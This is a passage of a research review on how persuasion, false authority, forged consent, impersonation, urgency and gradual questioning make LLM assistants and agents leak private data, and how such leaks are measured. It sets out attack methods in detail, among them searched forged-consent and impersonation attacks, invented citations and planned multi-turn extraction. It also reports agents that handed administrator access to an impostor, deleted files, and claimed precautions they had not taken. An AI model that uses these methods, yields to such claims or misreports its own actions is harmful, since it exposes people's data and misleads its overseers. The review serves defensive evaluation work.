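Researchers can reverse the calculation to recover the true rates, but this increases the uncertainty. In the example, the corrected uplift is again 15 points, but the interval widens to about 5.9 to 24.1 points, even if the researchers know the judge's error rates exactly. Normally they must estimate those rates from human-labelled answers, which widens the interval further. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a measured rate of 30%, estimating a single rate with an interval of 10 points takes about 200 labelled answers.

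All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose it still catches 90% of leaks after neutral requests but only 35% after claims of authority, perhaps because it treats the claims as true. It would then flag 13.5% of the neutral group and 12.5% of the authority group, and the false claim would seem to make the assistant slightly safer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, though not in a privacy test. Two models answered exam questions, and Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates. In one subject, the corrected result confidently favoured the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. For uplift, this means labelling samples of both the neutral and the persuasive conversations.

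Even when a judge is equally accurate on two systems, its errors can distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

Persuasion attacks are a particular risk for LLM judges because the attacker's text may sway the judge as well. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) put persuasive language into incorrect solutions to maths problems, and all 14 LLM judges it tested were susceptible, often giving the solutions inflated scores. The effect may not be as strong when judges look for leaks. Researchers can reduce the risk by withholding the attacker's message and showing the judge only the protected information and the model's answer. The judge then decides only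 whether the answer reveals the information, since the test's design already specifies whether the recipient had a right to it.

### String matching, LLM judges and auditing with tools

When researchers have planted the secret themselves, they can use string matching to search the model's answers for it. They typically remove spaces and punctuation first, so that a phone number still matches if the model formats it differently. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, and an attacker's persuasive language can't bias the scoring. Zheng and colleagues score their conversations this way.

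String matching works best for information with a fixed form. In *PrivDrift*, whose secrets were items such as phone numbers and card numbers, adding an LLM judge raised the share of conversations counted as leaks by at most 1.1 percentage points. A diagnosis is harder to detect because an assistant can reveal it by describing the treatment or by answering yes to a question. String matching also misses encoded text unless someone decodes it first.

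An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, but judges may use different definitions of a leak. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this on a large scale in *PrivacyEvalClaw*. They wrote 25,000 prompts asking for private details of 50 people, covering 70 types of information and 55 jailbreak strategies. They tested these on five open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, two of which had been modified to refuse less. Many of the strategies encode the request, use role play or forbid the model to refuse, so the study only partly tests persuasion.

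Nakka and colleagues gave the resulting 125,000 answers to LLM judges and to guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The evaluators often disagreed. One prompt was a request for a taxpayer number in Base64, a way of encoding text, and the model returned a string that decodes to a harmless phrase. One guard model incorrectly gave the decoded text as a nine-digit number, and others flagged the answer without decoding it. Another answer had "[REDACTED]" in place of the private detail. Three evaluators labeled it safe and three labeled it unsafe.

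Nakka and colleagues built an auditing agent, also called PrivacyEvalClaw, to deal with such cases. It is a language model with 33 tools, including guard models, decoders, personal data detectors and a module that examines conflicts between the other tools. It labels disclosure separately from assistance, so instructions for obtaining someone's document number do not count as a leak of the number.

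The evaluators were compared with human labels on 350 answers, 218 of which people had marked as disclosures. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote of 5 LLM judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
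| Best LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| Auditing agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| Auditing agent with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

The guard models' majority vote agreed with the human labels less often than simply labelling every answer a disclosure, which would have agreed 62% of the time. The agent did best, but with Qwen3.5-27B it beat a much smaller judge without tools by less than one point. It did better with Qwen3.6-Plus, but that may be due as much to the better model as to the tools, because the agreement figures don't include that model without tools.

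In a second evaluation, GPT-5.4-mini compared the agent's full record of each case with that of the same model without tools, and preferred the agent's 83% of the time. Much of this preference was for the agent's process, such as how deeply it had investigated. On the quality of the outcome alone, the agent won 47% of comparisons and lost 27%, but it lost more often than it won against two versions of itself with some tools removed. An audit cost 2.6 cents per answer, compared with 0.18 cents for a single judgement without tools. The tools leave a record that a person can check, and decoding settles some questions that a judge would otherwise guess at, but the evidence that they improve verdicts is weaker.

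PrivacyEvalClaw is instructed to count any concrete private detail linked to a named person as a disclosure, whatever its source and even if it is invented. In one case the model produced a bank letter with the account number 1234567890, which was labelled a leak both by the agent and by hand. Nakka and colleagues took the names from a public collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron, and as far as they know the details they asked for were not in it. A disclosure in this study therefore shows that the model complied with the request, but not that it had real information about the person. An invented medical history can still harm the person it names, though not in the same way as the release of a real one.

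This rule also complicates the comparison in the table. Nakka and colleagues told the agent to ignore whether a detail was accurate but left this out of the instructions for the plain LLM judges, so some of the agent's advantage may come from knowing the rule. Studies that plant a secret avoid the problem, because a match shows that the model passed on information it had received.

### The controls a fair test needs

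The basic control is the same request without persuasion, sent to the same model with the same settings. The two versions should also be about the same length, because extra text might affect the answer whatever it says. If the persuasive version adds a claim of authority, researchers can add neutral text of similar length to the control, such as a sentence about the clinic's opening hours. The Wharton group's closely matched controls are a stricter version of the same idea.

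Researchers also need to try both versions the same number of times. At the clinic, a neutral request leaks 10% of the time. If repeated attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one leak 65% of the time. Researchers who tried ten persuasive messages and only one neutral request could report a rise from 10% to 65% even if persuasion had no effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks, many of them not about privacy, and sent each one to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) 50 times without any attack. They used a setting that makes answers highly random, and for 83% of the requests at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, with about the same number of attempts, and 31% for a single plain request. The jailbreak's apparent advantage therefore shrinks from 57 points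 to about 5 when plain requests are also repeated, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges.

Repeating a request does not replace testing a variety of requests. Suppose the 200 trials in each group at the clinic were 20 requests sent ten times each. In the worst case, every repetition of a request gives the same result, and each group has only 20 independent trials. The interval for the uplift would then run from about −8 to 38 points, which is compatible with no effect.

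The last control is a set of legitimate requests that ought to succeed. Researchers first have to check that each test case is labelled correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from the earlier study and found that only one would clearly break the policy if answered, while two were clearly acceptable and seven were borderline. A privacy test with similar errors would penalise a model for sharing information it should share.

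For claims of authority, the legitimate requests come from the treating doctor, who truthfully claims that role. The assistant must be able to check something that distinguishes these requests from an impostor's. Otherwise, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, no assistant could do well on both. Suppose a new safeguard cuts leaks to impostors from 25% to 5%. It has improved the assistant's judgement if real doctors still get the patient's results, but if they are now refused too, at least part of the drop comes from refusing more people.

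## False authority and claimed permission

At the clinic, an impostor may send the assistant the same sentence as the treating doctor, but the assistant should give the result only to the doctor. Unlike flattery, a claim to be the doctor often justifies disclosure if it is true.

### Three forms of the claim

A stranger can cite an endorsement, for example by saying that a hospital's ethics board has approved the release of test results for a study. She is still unknown and the patient still hasn't agreed, but a different norm seems to apply because someone with authority appears to have permitted an exception.

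She can also impersonate someone entitled to the result, such as the doctor, an auditor or the patient's registered representative. This changes the apparent recipient, so the assistant doesn't have to make an exception to the clinic's rule, which requires it to give the doctor the result.

Or she can claim that the patient has consented, which changes the transmission principle. She may even admit to being a stranger, since patients can share their results with anyone they like.

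Any of these claims can be true without justifying the disclosure. The ethics board may have approved only the use of anonymous results. The doctor may be real but not treat this patient. The patient may have agreed to share the result only with her insurer, or may have agreed last year and since changed her mind. The assistant therefore needs to know both whether the claim is true and whether it covers this disclosure.

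An attacker can also combine the forms, for example by posing as the patient to grant permission and then asking the assistant for the result under another name.

### Why a message cannot authenticate its writer

A doctor covering a night shift, an auditor checking records, and a daughter collecting a result for her father use the same words as an impostor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an assistant that has only those words to judge by cannot turn away fewer honest people without serving more impostors.

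Asking for more evidence helps only if impostors find it harder to supply than honest people do. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of an impostor after the evidence = odds before × (chance that an impostor supplies it ÷ chance that an honest writer supplies it)

Suppose that 1 in 20 people who claim to be the treating doctor is an impostor. The claim doesn't help the assistant tell impostors from doctors, because everyone in the group has made it. If the assistant asks questions that 95% of doctors and 60% of impostors can answer, the probability that someone who passes is an impostor falls only from 5% to about 3.2%. If it instead requires a login that 99% of doctors and 1% of impostors can complete, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,900. These figures are invented, but they show why a fluent, detailed answer can be poor evidence of identity.

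Models sometimes accept a user's answers to technical questions as proof that the user is a developer. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user had helped to develop them. None of the five accepted the claim alone. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write a test that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote a test but still said that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote the questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The answers drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and the models had no records to check them against.

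The study reports one outcome per model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also didn't test personal data. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user now had more access, both said no, and Llama continued to refuse requests for passwords and server details. They conclude that a model can be wrong about who someone is without giving that person new privileges. The clinic offers less protection because its rule makes access depend on identity. An assistant that mistook the stranger for the treating doctor would be following the rule when it gave her the result.

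A company's policy can also set a weak test of identity. In one transcript in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer service agent accepted a matching e-mail address and billing address as proof of identity, as its policy allowed, although a relative or former flatmate might know both.

Asking a security question doesn't protect privacy if the model doesn't compare the answer with the record. *KC-Bench* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop whose customers gave credentials that conflicted with the shop's records. The agents often missed the conflict, even when it was explicit, and did no better with one simple query than with three complicated requests. The test used synthetic data, but the same mistake in a real shop could expose customers' addresses and order histories.

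People make these mistakes too. Zhao and Lin (2026) collected 37 public incidents to help design the tests for AI agents in *DEPUTYBENCH*. In one incident, a caller impersonated an account holder at the bank Permanent TSB, and in another, an unauthorised person received a patient handover sheet at NHS Fife, a Scottish health board.

### How far accounts and outside checks solve it

The clinic should use authenticated accounts instead of asking the model to judge identity, though this only partly solves the problem. An account provides evidence that an impostor can't produce by writing well, and the system can check it before the model sees any private data.

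*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) shows the benefit of checking a requester's details before an agent sees any customer data. It tested 13 customer service agents with a lookup tool that sometimes returned the wrong one of two matching customers. When this happened, the agents nearly always assumed the profile was the requester's, and they leaked the other customer's data in nearly all of these conversations. When the server instead checked the customer's street before returning anything, the wrong customer's full details could no longer leak, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as when there was only one matching customer. However, the user in that test was truthful, and an impostor who knew the street would pass the check.

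An account check also has to cover every route to the assistant. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester changed his display name on Discord, a chat service, to that of an agent's owner. In an existing channel, the agent checked his permanent user ID and refused him. In a new channel, where the ID was also available, it relied on the name and the tone of the conversation instead, and at his request it shut itself down, deleted files and handed over administrator access.

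A claim of consent may also arrive in a document rather than from the person asking. For example, a referral letter could falsely state that the patient has agreed to share her results. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it might treat the claim as established fact weeks later. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) addresses such attacks. In its threat model, only a person's own statements can grant authority over that person, and the system keeps a trusted record of where each input came from. An attacker therefore cannot make the system record the letter's claim as the patient's own message.

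Even after establishing who someone is, a model must still decide what that person may see. Zhao and Lin tested this decision on 12 models, using simulated companies whose records showed whether a request was permitted. Each prohibited request had a legitimate counterpart with the same business purpose. In one group of tasks, the caller might not be the account holder or a registered representative. The companies' software deliberately lacked some access checks, so the models had to make those checks themselves.

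Across all the tasks, which also included payments and data exports, the models took a prohibited action in 12.0% of the runs where they should have held back. They completed 90.4% of the legitimate tasks. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two safest models, took a prohibited action in 0.9% of runs but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished. Seed 2.1 Turbo took a prohibited action in 37.3% of runs.

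Zhao and Lin then removed the deciding evidence from the records in 27 tasks. Six models carried out the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the evidence was missing, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that they had no permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 failures with missing evidence. In one of these, the models needed consent from everyone concerned but went ahead in 10 of 36 runs, even though the records showed consent for four people and nothing for the other two. Without the four privacy tasks, the gap shrank from 6.8 to 1.8 percentage points, which is compatible with no difference. This pattern suggests that models may treat an incomplete record of consent as good enough, but it needs confirmation because Zhao and Lin identified it only after seeing the results.

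Outside checks therefore solve the problem when a trustworthy record exists, covers the request and controls access. They leave out honest people who have no account or no recorded permission, who may include the daughter collecting her father's result. A clinic can refer her to a staff member who can phone her father, but the assistant cannot confirm his permission by asking her to explain more.

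### A simulation of attack and defence

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) studied attackers that can keep revising their claims. Each simulation has three AI agents. The data subject's agent gives private details to a holder, which Zhang and Yang call the "data sender" because it could send the details on. The attacker's agent then tries to get the details from the holder. For example, a client tells his lawyer about the crimes he is accused of, and the lawyer's pen pal tries to find out about them. The agents communicate through imitations of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. The data subject's agent stops acting once it has shared the details, so it never consents to their disclosure, and every disclosure to the attacker is a failure.

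The main measure is "leak velocity", which reflects both how much leaks and how soon. It is 100% if the holder discloses everything in its first action and 0% if it discloses nothing. The leakage rate, which ignores timing, can't be lower than the average leak velocity and is usually somewhat higher.

In 100 scenarios with basic instructions, leak velocity was 31.2% when GPT-4.1 mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model, played every role. It rose only to 33.0% when the larger GPT-4.1 was the attacker, but fell to 16.5% when GPT-4.1 was the holder. The more capable attacker did not come up with much better strategies on its own, so Zhang and Yang built a search method to find better ones.

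They chose five scenarios in which little leaked at first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read transcripts of earlier attempts and wrote new instructions for the attacker. In each of ten rounds, the search tried 30 sets of instructions once each and ran the most promising set ten more times. When a set beat all earlier ones, its transcripts guided the next round of all 30. A similar search then rewrote the holder's instructions, looking for one defence that worked in all five scenarios. The two searches took turns:

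1. Plain requests produced a leak velocity of 3.4%.
2. The attack search arrived at false claims of consent, often with added urgency, and leak velocity rose to 76.0%. In one scenario an employer wanted to know about the personal struggles of an employee's partner. An appeal to the employee's loyalty reached only 7%, but citing an official internal review reached 96%.
3. The defence search told the holder to get explicit confirmation from the data subject. Leak velocity fell to 2.5%.
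4. The attacker began to write to the holder as the data subject, grant consent, and then ask for the details under its own name. Leak velocity rose to 42.2%.
5. The new defence set out a fixed procedure. The holder checks who sent each message, ignores forwarded consent, contacts the data subject directly and waits for a reply from that person's own account. Leak velocity fell to 7.1%, and Zhang and Yang found no third attack that raised it further.

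In the fourth stage, the attacker sent the false message from their own account. The holder could have detected the impersonation from the sender's address, but often ignored the address. The final defence makes the holder check it, so it would offer little protection against someone who had taken over the data subject's account.

Zhang and Yang tried the same attacks and defences with other models as the holder. The table gives leak velocity at each stage, with GPT-4.1 mini as the attacker throughout.

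| Holder | Plain request | Forged consent | Holder confirms consent | Impersonation | Holder verifies identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.3% | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
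| gpt-oss-20B | 3.0% | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Forged consent worked on every model. Impersonation was less effective on models the search had not targeted. The identity procedure helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 nano or gpt-oss-20B, and Qwen3-32B leaked slightly more with it. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models fail to follow such detailed instructions. Longer reasoning rarely helped against impersonation. The models' reasoning typically began with the mistaken premise that they had consent and continued from there.

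The precise procedure mattered more than a general warning. Zhang and Yang asked a language model to write a thorough defence without any search. The resulting defence required the holder to verify the requester's identity and need for the information. With this defence, leak velocity was 1.4% against plain requests but 46.3% after a new attack search. When they adapted the searched attacks to the 100 other scenarios, forged consent raised leak velocity from 31.2% to 49.4%. The identity procedure kept it below 5% against impersonation.

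In a test of impersonation on GPT-5.1, which was operating a live Outlook account through a web browser, the model disclosed a mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate runs from about 15% to 95%, but the test shows that the failure also occurs outside the simulated applications.

The final defence made the holder less helpful in ordinary conversation. When the other agent only wanted to chat, the holder responded helpfully 93.4% of the time with its basic instructions and 31.2% with the identity procedure. Adding one sentence that told it to deal normally with messages that didn't concern sensitive information raised this to 96.2% without increasing leakage. But chatting is an easy test, and the study can't show whether the holder would release the details when it should, because the data subject never consented.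 A clinic would need to know that before adopting the procedure.

The study also does not isolate the effect of each claim, because the search often combined forged consent with urgency or pressure. A test that isolates these effects must also ensure that the protected fact is in the model's context. In *MemArena*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested whether assistants that remember private conversations respect rules about who may be told what. Assistants that received exactly the relevant conversations leaked heavily, whereas those with other memory systems failed to retrieve the protected fact. An assistant that reveals nothing to a false claimant may therefore have failed to retrieve the fact rather than refused to share it.

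*The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that models leak more personal data to other AI agents than to humans. Its 222 scenarios covered health care, finance, law and company records. A technical setting might also have made the request seem more official, so an additional test on GPT-4o included a human requester in a similar technical role. Tests in which the requester claims to be a doctor or auditor need a similar control that keeps the professional tone but removes the claim to be entitled to the data.

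### Citing a source and impersonating an official

Research on endorsements began with harmful questions rather than tests in which a model guards someone's records. *The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether invented references could persuade models to answer questions from general collections of harmful requests. Its method, DarkCite, chose a type of source to suit the question, such as a research paper or a code repository, and generated a reference that seemed to support it. DarkCite succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 68% for earlier methods.

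Models were more likely to comply when a prompt cited a research paper or a GitHub code repository than when it cited a blog post or news article. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data. They searched six kinds of text for keywords and found that some dangerous topics were concentrated in particular sources, such as malware on GitHub. Their explanation is plausible, but the match between topics and sources doesn't prove it. They also proposed a defence that tells the model to check whether a cited source is genuine and whether the content is harmful. It raised the average share of attacks blocked from 11% to 74%, but because the two checks were combined, it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking the source.

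Checking cited sources would not stop a stranger who claims to be the treating doctor, because she cites none. A login would stop her, but it wouldn't stop a real receptionist who has logged in from citing an invented policy that lets receptionists read test results. Actually being the treating doctor would normally entitle the stranger to see a patient's result, whereas a research paper, even a genuine one, has no bearing on whether she may see it.

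Studies that group invented sources and impersonation under "authority" can mislead, because their results depend on the mix. Suppose an assistant leaks 5% of the time when given invented sources and 60% of the time when someone impersonates a doctor. Its leakage rate for authority would be 10.5% in a test with 90 invented sources and 10 impersonations, but 54.5% in a test with 10 invented sources and 90 impersonations. The Wharton group's authority message cited a famous developer's assurance. It tested an endorsement, so its uplift is weak evidence of how the same models would treat someone who claimed to be that developer.

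## Urgency, emotional pressure and gradual questioning

A stranger who can't pass as the treating doctor may instead say that she needs the result in five minutes, that she will lose her job without it, or that the assistant is being cruel to a frightened woman. None of this gives her a right to the result, but it makes refusing seem harmful. She can also ask small questions about the patient instead of asking for the result.

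### How pressure differs from a claim of entitlement

A short calculation separates the two. Let *q* be the probability, as the assistant sees it, that the writer is entitled to the result. Turning away an entitled writer does harm *R*, and disclosing to anyone else does harm *D*. Disclosing then does less expected harm than refusing when

*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *D*, or equivalently *q* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

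If a wrongful disclosure is nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the assistant should disclose only when it is more than 90% sure that the writer is entitled to the information. A false claim to be the doctor raises the assistant's confidence, while pressure leaves that confidence unchanged and raises the estimated harm of a wrongful refusal. If an urgent plea makes the two harms look equal, the threshold drops to 50%, and an assistant that is 60% sure will disclose. Language models don't necessarily weigh requests this way, but the calculation shows what each kind of message would change.

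The clinic wrote its rule so that the assistant wouldn't have to do this weighing, but pressure can lead the assistant to do it anyway. Urgency also discourages the assistant from checking with the patient, because a deadline makes the delay seem unacceptable. This may be why the attackers in Zhang and Yang's simulation often added urgency to forged consent.

A claim that the patient herself is in danger puts pressure on the assistant, but it is also relevant to the decision, because a real emergency can change who may be given her information. The assistant should have the claim checked, as it would a claim of consent.

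### Neutral, justified and high-pressure requests

*PrivDrift* compares levels of pressure directly. It uses 1,000 conversations, 900 of them synthetic and 100 written by people. In each, a user first gives an assistant one secret as part of an ordinary task, either a phone number, an e-mail address, a US Social Security number or a credit card number. The request for the secret comes immediately afterwards in about a fifth of the conversations, and after two to six exchanges on other subjects in the rest.

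The final request comes in three versions. The neutral version asks for the detail mentioned earlier, the justified version adds a reason, such as needing the detail for a form, and the high-pressure version is urgent. Three large models answered all three versions for every conversation.

| Model | Neutral | Justified | High-pressure | Change from neutral to high-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
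| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3% | 40.5% | 32.9% | −6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.1% | 22.0% | 29.2% | +1.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% | +1.9 points |

Pressure clearly lowered leakage for GPT-OSS-120B. The increases for the other two models are too small to show much. If the two sets of answers were independent, the margin of error on each difference would be about 4 points, though comparing matched conversations could narrow it. The justified request had a larger effect on those two models, lowering leakage by 5 to 6 points. Perhaps the mention of a form suggested that the number would be shared more widely, but the experiment can't confirm this.

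The type of secret mattered far more than the pressure.

| Secret | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Credit card number | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Phone number | 70.9% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| E-mail address | 78.2% | 57.1% | 81.1% |

Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It was 0.59 to 0.77 between the type of secret and leakage, depending on the model, and about 0.07 between pressure and leakage for all three models. The models seem to treat certain formats as sensitive and protect little else. Because GPT-OSS-120B almost never revealed a card or Social Security number, nearly all of its 6.4-point drop in leakage must have come from phone numbers and e-mail addresses. If those were about half the secrets, their leakage fell by about 13 points.

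A diagnosis has no fixed format, so these rates don't apply to clinical settings. The paper also describes no instruction to keep the information secret, and nothing in the test indicates that the person asking is not the user who supplied it. A user who asks for her own phone number should normally get it. The paper is concerned with shared sessions and planted instructions, where the request could come from someone else, but a model had no way to tell these cases apart. The comparison between requests is therefore more informative than the overall leakage rates. Each level also used only one style of request, so the results can't separate the effect of urgency from that of other kinds of pressure, such as threats or pleas for sympathy.

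### How harmless answers add up

Gradual questioning can reveal a secret even if no single answer contains it. Suppose the stranger knows that the patient has one of eight conditions. She asks the assistant whether the patient must fast before her next visit, and it says yes, which leaves the four conditions that require fasting. She then asks whether the patient will need someone to drive her home, and it says no, which rules out two of those four. Finally, she asks whether the patient has to renew her prescription every month. This is true for only one of the two remaining conditions, so either answer identifies the diagnosis.

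Each answer doubled the probability of the true diagnosis, from 1/8 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. In general, *n* yes/no answers can separate up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten answers could pick out one possibility from 1,024. Real questions rarely split the possibilities this evenly, but an attacker can use each answer to choose her next question.

An output filter that checks one answer at a time finds no diagnosis in any of them. Each answer might be appropriate on its own, for instance to a neighbour who has offered the patient a lift. Selective refusal doesn't solve the problem either, because if the assistant answers when the truth is no but declines whenever it is yes, the questioner can infer a yes from the refusal.

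### An attacker that plans its questions

Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, built an automated questioner to test how well agents protect private information in long conversations. They call the method CMPL (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage). In one scenario, a hospital's agent helps an insurance agent verify a claim. The hospital's agent may share only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, current conditions, most recent visit and billing information for the claim. In the other, an agent arranges a job interview and may reveal only the free slots in its user's calendar.

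The agents' strict privacy directives put protecting private information above being helpful, supplied a standard refusal and ruled out any later exception. Das and colleagues chose this wording because it had held up well against single-message attacks.

In each round, one component of the attacker reads the conversation so far and writes or updates a three-to-six-step plan for extracting the protected fact. Another component turns the current step into a polite message that fits the official task. A "reactive" version of the attacker plans only its next move. Both attackers and agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters that is now several generations old. Each conversation could last up to 100 exchanges.

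Das and colleagues compared their attackers with two earlier ones. One, a single-message attacker, came from *Air Gap* (2024), where one message had cut an agent's protection of private data from 94% to 45%. This attacker got 100 separate attempts per person, to match the 100 exchanges. The table shows how many of 20 people's protected facts each attacker obtained.

| Protected fact | Single messages | Earlier multi-turn attacker | Planning attacker | Reactive attacker |
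|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 3 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Other job interviews | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Confidential meetings | 0 | 0 | 7 or 9 | 5, 7 or 9 |

The paper gives conflicting counts for confidential meetings. Its other figures are imprecise because they cover only 20 people. For example, 13 out of 20 is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 85%. The data are not enough to show that the new attackers beat the earlier multi-turn one on family history, but the gap in the interview scenario is too large to attribute to chance. The attacker's own model also mattered. The planning attacker got the family history of 11 people with an 8-billion-parameter model and 18 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

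Honest insurers and interviewers usually finished within two to five exchanges, and the agents leaked nothing to them. The attackers generally delayed finishing the task, which kept the agents talking.

To track leakage over time, Das and colleagues calculate a likelihood for each turn:

likelihood at turn *t* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*t*)

Here *P* is the share of conversations that have leaked by turn *t*. For the planning attacker, this likelihood usually peaked after 10 to 20 turns and then declined. For the reactive attacker, it was highest at the start. Das and colleagues suggest that attackers grow repetitive and that agents become more guarded once the attacker's intent is obvious.

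The decline is also partly due to the formula, which gives the constant chance of a leak per turn that would have produced all the leaks so far. That figure falls whenever new leaks stop. If 45% of conversations had leaked by turn 20 and none leaked afterwards, it would drop from about 3% at turn 20 to 0.6% at turn 100. The most easily persuaded agents would also have leaked early, leaving the more resistant ones. The decline is therefore weak evidence that an agent becomes safer as a conversation goes on. With the 70-billion-parameter attacker, the likelihood of a leak stayed considerable until about turn 60.

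The attackers used little pressure. Das and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in successful conversations, and 40% to 50% of the labels were for systematic probing. Broad questions made up 20% to 30%, as did direct requests for the protected fact. Appeals to authority appeared occasionally, and only in the insurance scenario.

In one conversation about a patient with back pain, the attacker asked about the claims process, then about recurring health problems, then about how the patient's family supported his treatment. The agent refused the question about support with its standard reply. When the attacker changed the subject slightly and asked about health problems that ran in the family, the agent disclosed both parents' conditions. It had already mentioned an old knee operation, which its instructions also protected. The study's success rate doesn't include details like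 the operation, because it counts only the fact the attacker was trying to obtain.

### Becoming confident about an unstated fact

Das and colleagues also gave the attacker a component that guesses a patient's mental health condition from a list. To estimate its confidence, the component divides the conversation into 20 pieces, leaves out one piece at a time and guesses again from the rest. Its confidence is the share of these guesses that match the guess from the full conversation.

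The planning attacker correctly identified the condition of 14 of 20 patients at a confidence threshold of 90%. The reactive attacker did best at a threshold of 100%, where it identified 12 of 20. The agent stated the condition in some of these conversations, but in others the attacker had to infer it. In one, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression.

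In conversations that led to a correct guess, the attacker's estimated probability for the true condition was on average higher than at the start, and on some turns it was about 0.9 higher. In unsuccessful conversations, it was usually lower than at the start but sometimes also rose by about 0.9. An attacker can therefore assign a high probability to the true condition at some point in a conversation that is counted as safe in the success rate.

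The attacker's confidence didn't guarantee accuracy. It wrongly diagnosed every patient who had no mental health condition, because it took general talk about anxiety or depression as a hint. For another patient, it replaced a correct guess at 90% confidence with a wrong one at 100%. An outsider can't easily tell these mistakes from correct diagnoses, and a false belief that someone is depressed can also harm that person.

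### Pressure within a longer deception

Fraudsters often combine gradual requests with urgency and emotion. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on AI agents that manage a user's payments, messages and passwords. Its 320 tasks, written in Chinese and English, draw on documented fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. GPT-5.4 played the attacker and could reach the agent only through messages.

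The dialogue has four phases, in which the attacker builds trust, introduces a topic, applies increasing pressure and then withdraws. The attacker combines impersonation of relatives, pressure from authority, invented urgency, emotional appeals and small first requests. If the agent refuses an urgent request, the attacker may switch to an emotional one. In one task, someone posing as the user's mother says that the user's father is in hospital. She asks for small sums for parking and medicine, then for larger payments, and later for the login to a patient portal.

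An attack counts as successful if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away information. He and colleagues report the money separately but give no separate success rate for information. The information was mostly login details, since every task had to end in financial loss or stolen credentials. A stolen portal password could expose medical records, but the study doesn't test whether an agent would reveal a diagnosis in conversation. The table gives results for six of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks.

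| Model | Successful attacks (money or information) | Average money lost per task | Checkable claims that the agent checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% |

A model's resistance in one language didn't predict its resistance in the other. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.1% of the time in English, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 fell to 38.8%. He et al. wrote separate tasks for the two languages, with different relationships and customs, so the scenarios may explain the difference as much as the language does.

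The agents checked few claims, even when they could have contacted the supposed relative. DeepSeek V4 checked most often and still fell for three-quarters of the attacks. Some agents also claimed to have taken precautions that they hadn't. Across the 160 Chinese tasks, He et al. counted 195 instances in which Opus 4.6 claimed without basis to have done something.

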